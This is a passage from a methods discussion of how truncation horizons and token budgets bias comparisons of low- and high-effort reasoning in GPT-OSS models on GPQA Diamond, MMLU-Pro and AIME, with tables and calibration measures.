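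This comparison favours the lower setting because the horizon is the length of its own run. The low-effort trace always ends when the model is ready to answer, while the high-effort trace is usually cut off partway through. Using a fixed horizon of 512 tokens for both removes this advantage and reduces the lower setting's lead to between 2.8 and 19.0 points. The last two columns of the table show how much of this remaining lead comes from pairs in which the high-effort run was unfinished.

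| Model and benchmark | Lower setting | Lead at its own finishing point | Lead at 512 tokens | From pairs where neither finished | From pairs where only the lower setting finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA Diamond | Low | 14.5 | 10.6 | −1.0 | +11.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA Diamond | Medium | 17.4 | 5.3 | +1.9 | +3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU-Pro | Low | 20.9 | 4.6 | −0.1 | +6.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU-Pro | Medium | 18.0 | 2.8 | −0.3 | +3.4 |
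| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | Low | 23.6 | 19.0 | +3.2 | +15.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | Medium | 23.6 | 7.5 | +1.9 | +5.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Pro | Low | 26.3 | 7.7 | +0.4 | +7.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Pro | Medium | 24.2 | 5.3 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

Pairs in which only the lower setting had finished account for most of the lead in every row. This is partly because such pairs were common when low effort was compared with high effort, making up 60% to 74% of the total. But for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on GPQA Diamond, they made up only 13.5% of pairs and still contributed 3.4 points of the 5.3-point lead. Among pairs in which neither run had finished, none of the eight differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

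The results therefore don't show that high effort reasons worse. Given time to finish, it does better. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports these scores for completed runs without tools:

| Model and benchmark | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA Diamond | 56.8% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
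| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |

When Carlon and colleagues cut GPT-OSS-120B's high-effort traces at the length of the low-effort ones, the model got 41.4% of the GPQA Diamond questions right. OpenAI's figure for high effort is 80.1%, which suggests that most of the benefit of high effort comes later in the trace. Stopping a longer run when the shorter one finishes therefore makes the longer run difficult to judge.

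The choice of horizon can also change how large the lead looks. On the open-ended mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored higher at low effort than at high effort by 12.0 points at 512 tokens, 19.8 at 1,024 and 8.0 at 4,096. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the low-effort score rose by less than two points and the high-effort score by almost twelve.

### Confident mistakes

Finishing earlier improved accuracy but not every measure of the model's probabilities. Carlon and colleagues used two such measures, and lower is better for both. Log loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave the right option. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in all the options' probabilities and can't exceed 2.

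When the lower-effort run finished, it had a better Brier score than the unfinished high-effort run in seven of the eight comparisons, but a worse log loss in all eight. When a finished trace reaches a wrong answer, the model is almost certain of that answer. The model gave the right option a probability below 1 in 10,000 after 21–36% of the finished lower-effort traces, compared with 0.2–12% of the cut high-effort traces.

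Log loss is much higher for confident mistakes. It is 1.4 when the right option gets a probability of 0.25, and 9.2 when it gets 0.0001. A user who only wants the most accurate answer at the deadline can ignore this difference, but it matters a great deal to a developer who uses the probabilities to decide which answers a person should check, because the wrong answers look as certain as the right ones.

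### Choosing a comparison

If a deadline makes unfinished replies worthless, the evaluator should compare correct completions. If the system can force an answer when time runs out, accuracy when stopped is the right measure. In either case, low effort or a concise prompt may be a good choice for a tight deadline even if it lowers final accuracy. But token counts are only a rough substitute for time because models generate tokens at different speeds.

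*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends reporting every score with the token limit, the distribution of output lengths, the share of outputs that reached the limit, and the stopping conditions. Without this information, readers can attribute a low score to a lack of ability when a tight limit caused it, as in Nie and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B.

When many questions share a token budget, a run that finishes early leaves tokens for the others, so the evaluator should compare settings at the same average use instead of the same limit. Average use under a limit of B tokens is the mean of min(L, B), where L is a run's length without the limit. With a limit of 3,500 tokens, the three runs on the prime-factor problem use 1,478, 3,032 and 3,500 tokens, an average of 2,670. Median lengths, which Carlon and colleagues report for completed runs, aren't enough for this comparison because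 a few very long runs can use a large part of the budget.

To compare the quality of unfinished reasoning, an evaluator needs pairs in which neither run has finished, with the same prompt and answer prefix for both. The best horizon is one at which almost no run has finished, so that few questions drop out. When Carlon and colleagues tested the prompt with a stated token limit on GPQA Diamond, neither run had finished at 512 tokens in 97.6% of pairs. In those pairs, the difference was −0.8 points, with an interval from −2.8 to +1.2. This is much better evidence about the partial traces than a comparison of the few runs still unfinished at 8,192 tokens, but it covers only the opening of the reasoning. To judge all of the reasoning, the evaluator has to let both runs finish.

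Selection is less of a problem when the evaluator compares two ways of answering from the same trace, because both are applied to the same unfinished runs. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of seven newer models on five multiple-choice benchmarks and compared each model's own forced answer with the choice of Jev, a separate model that scores the options without writing anything. At 1,500 tokens, Jev was ahead by 4.1 points over all runs and by 8.6 points on the runs that the limit had cut. The overall figure is smaller because finished runs kept the same answer under both methods. By 64,000 tokens the two methods were within 0.1 points, mainly because few runs were still unfinished.
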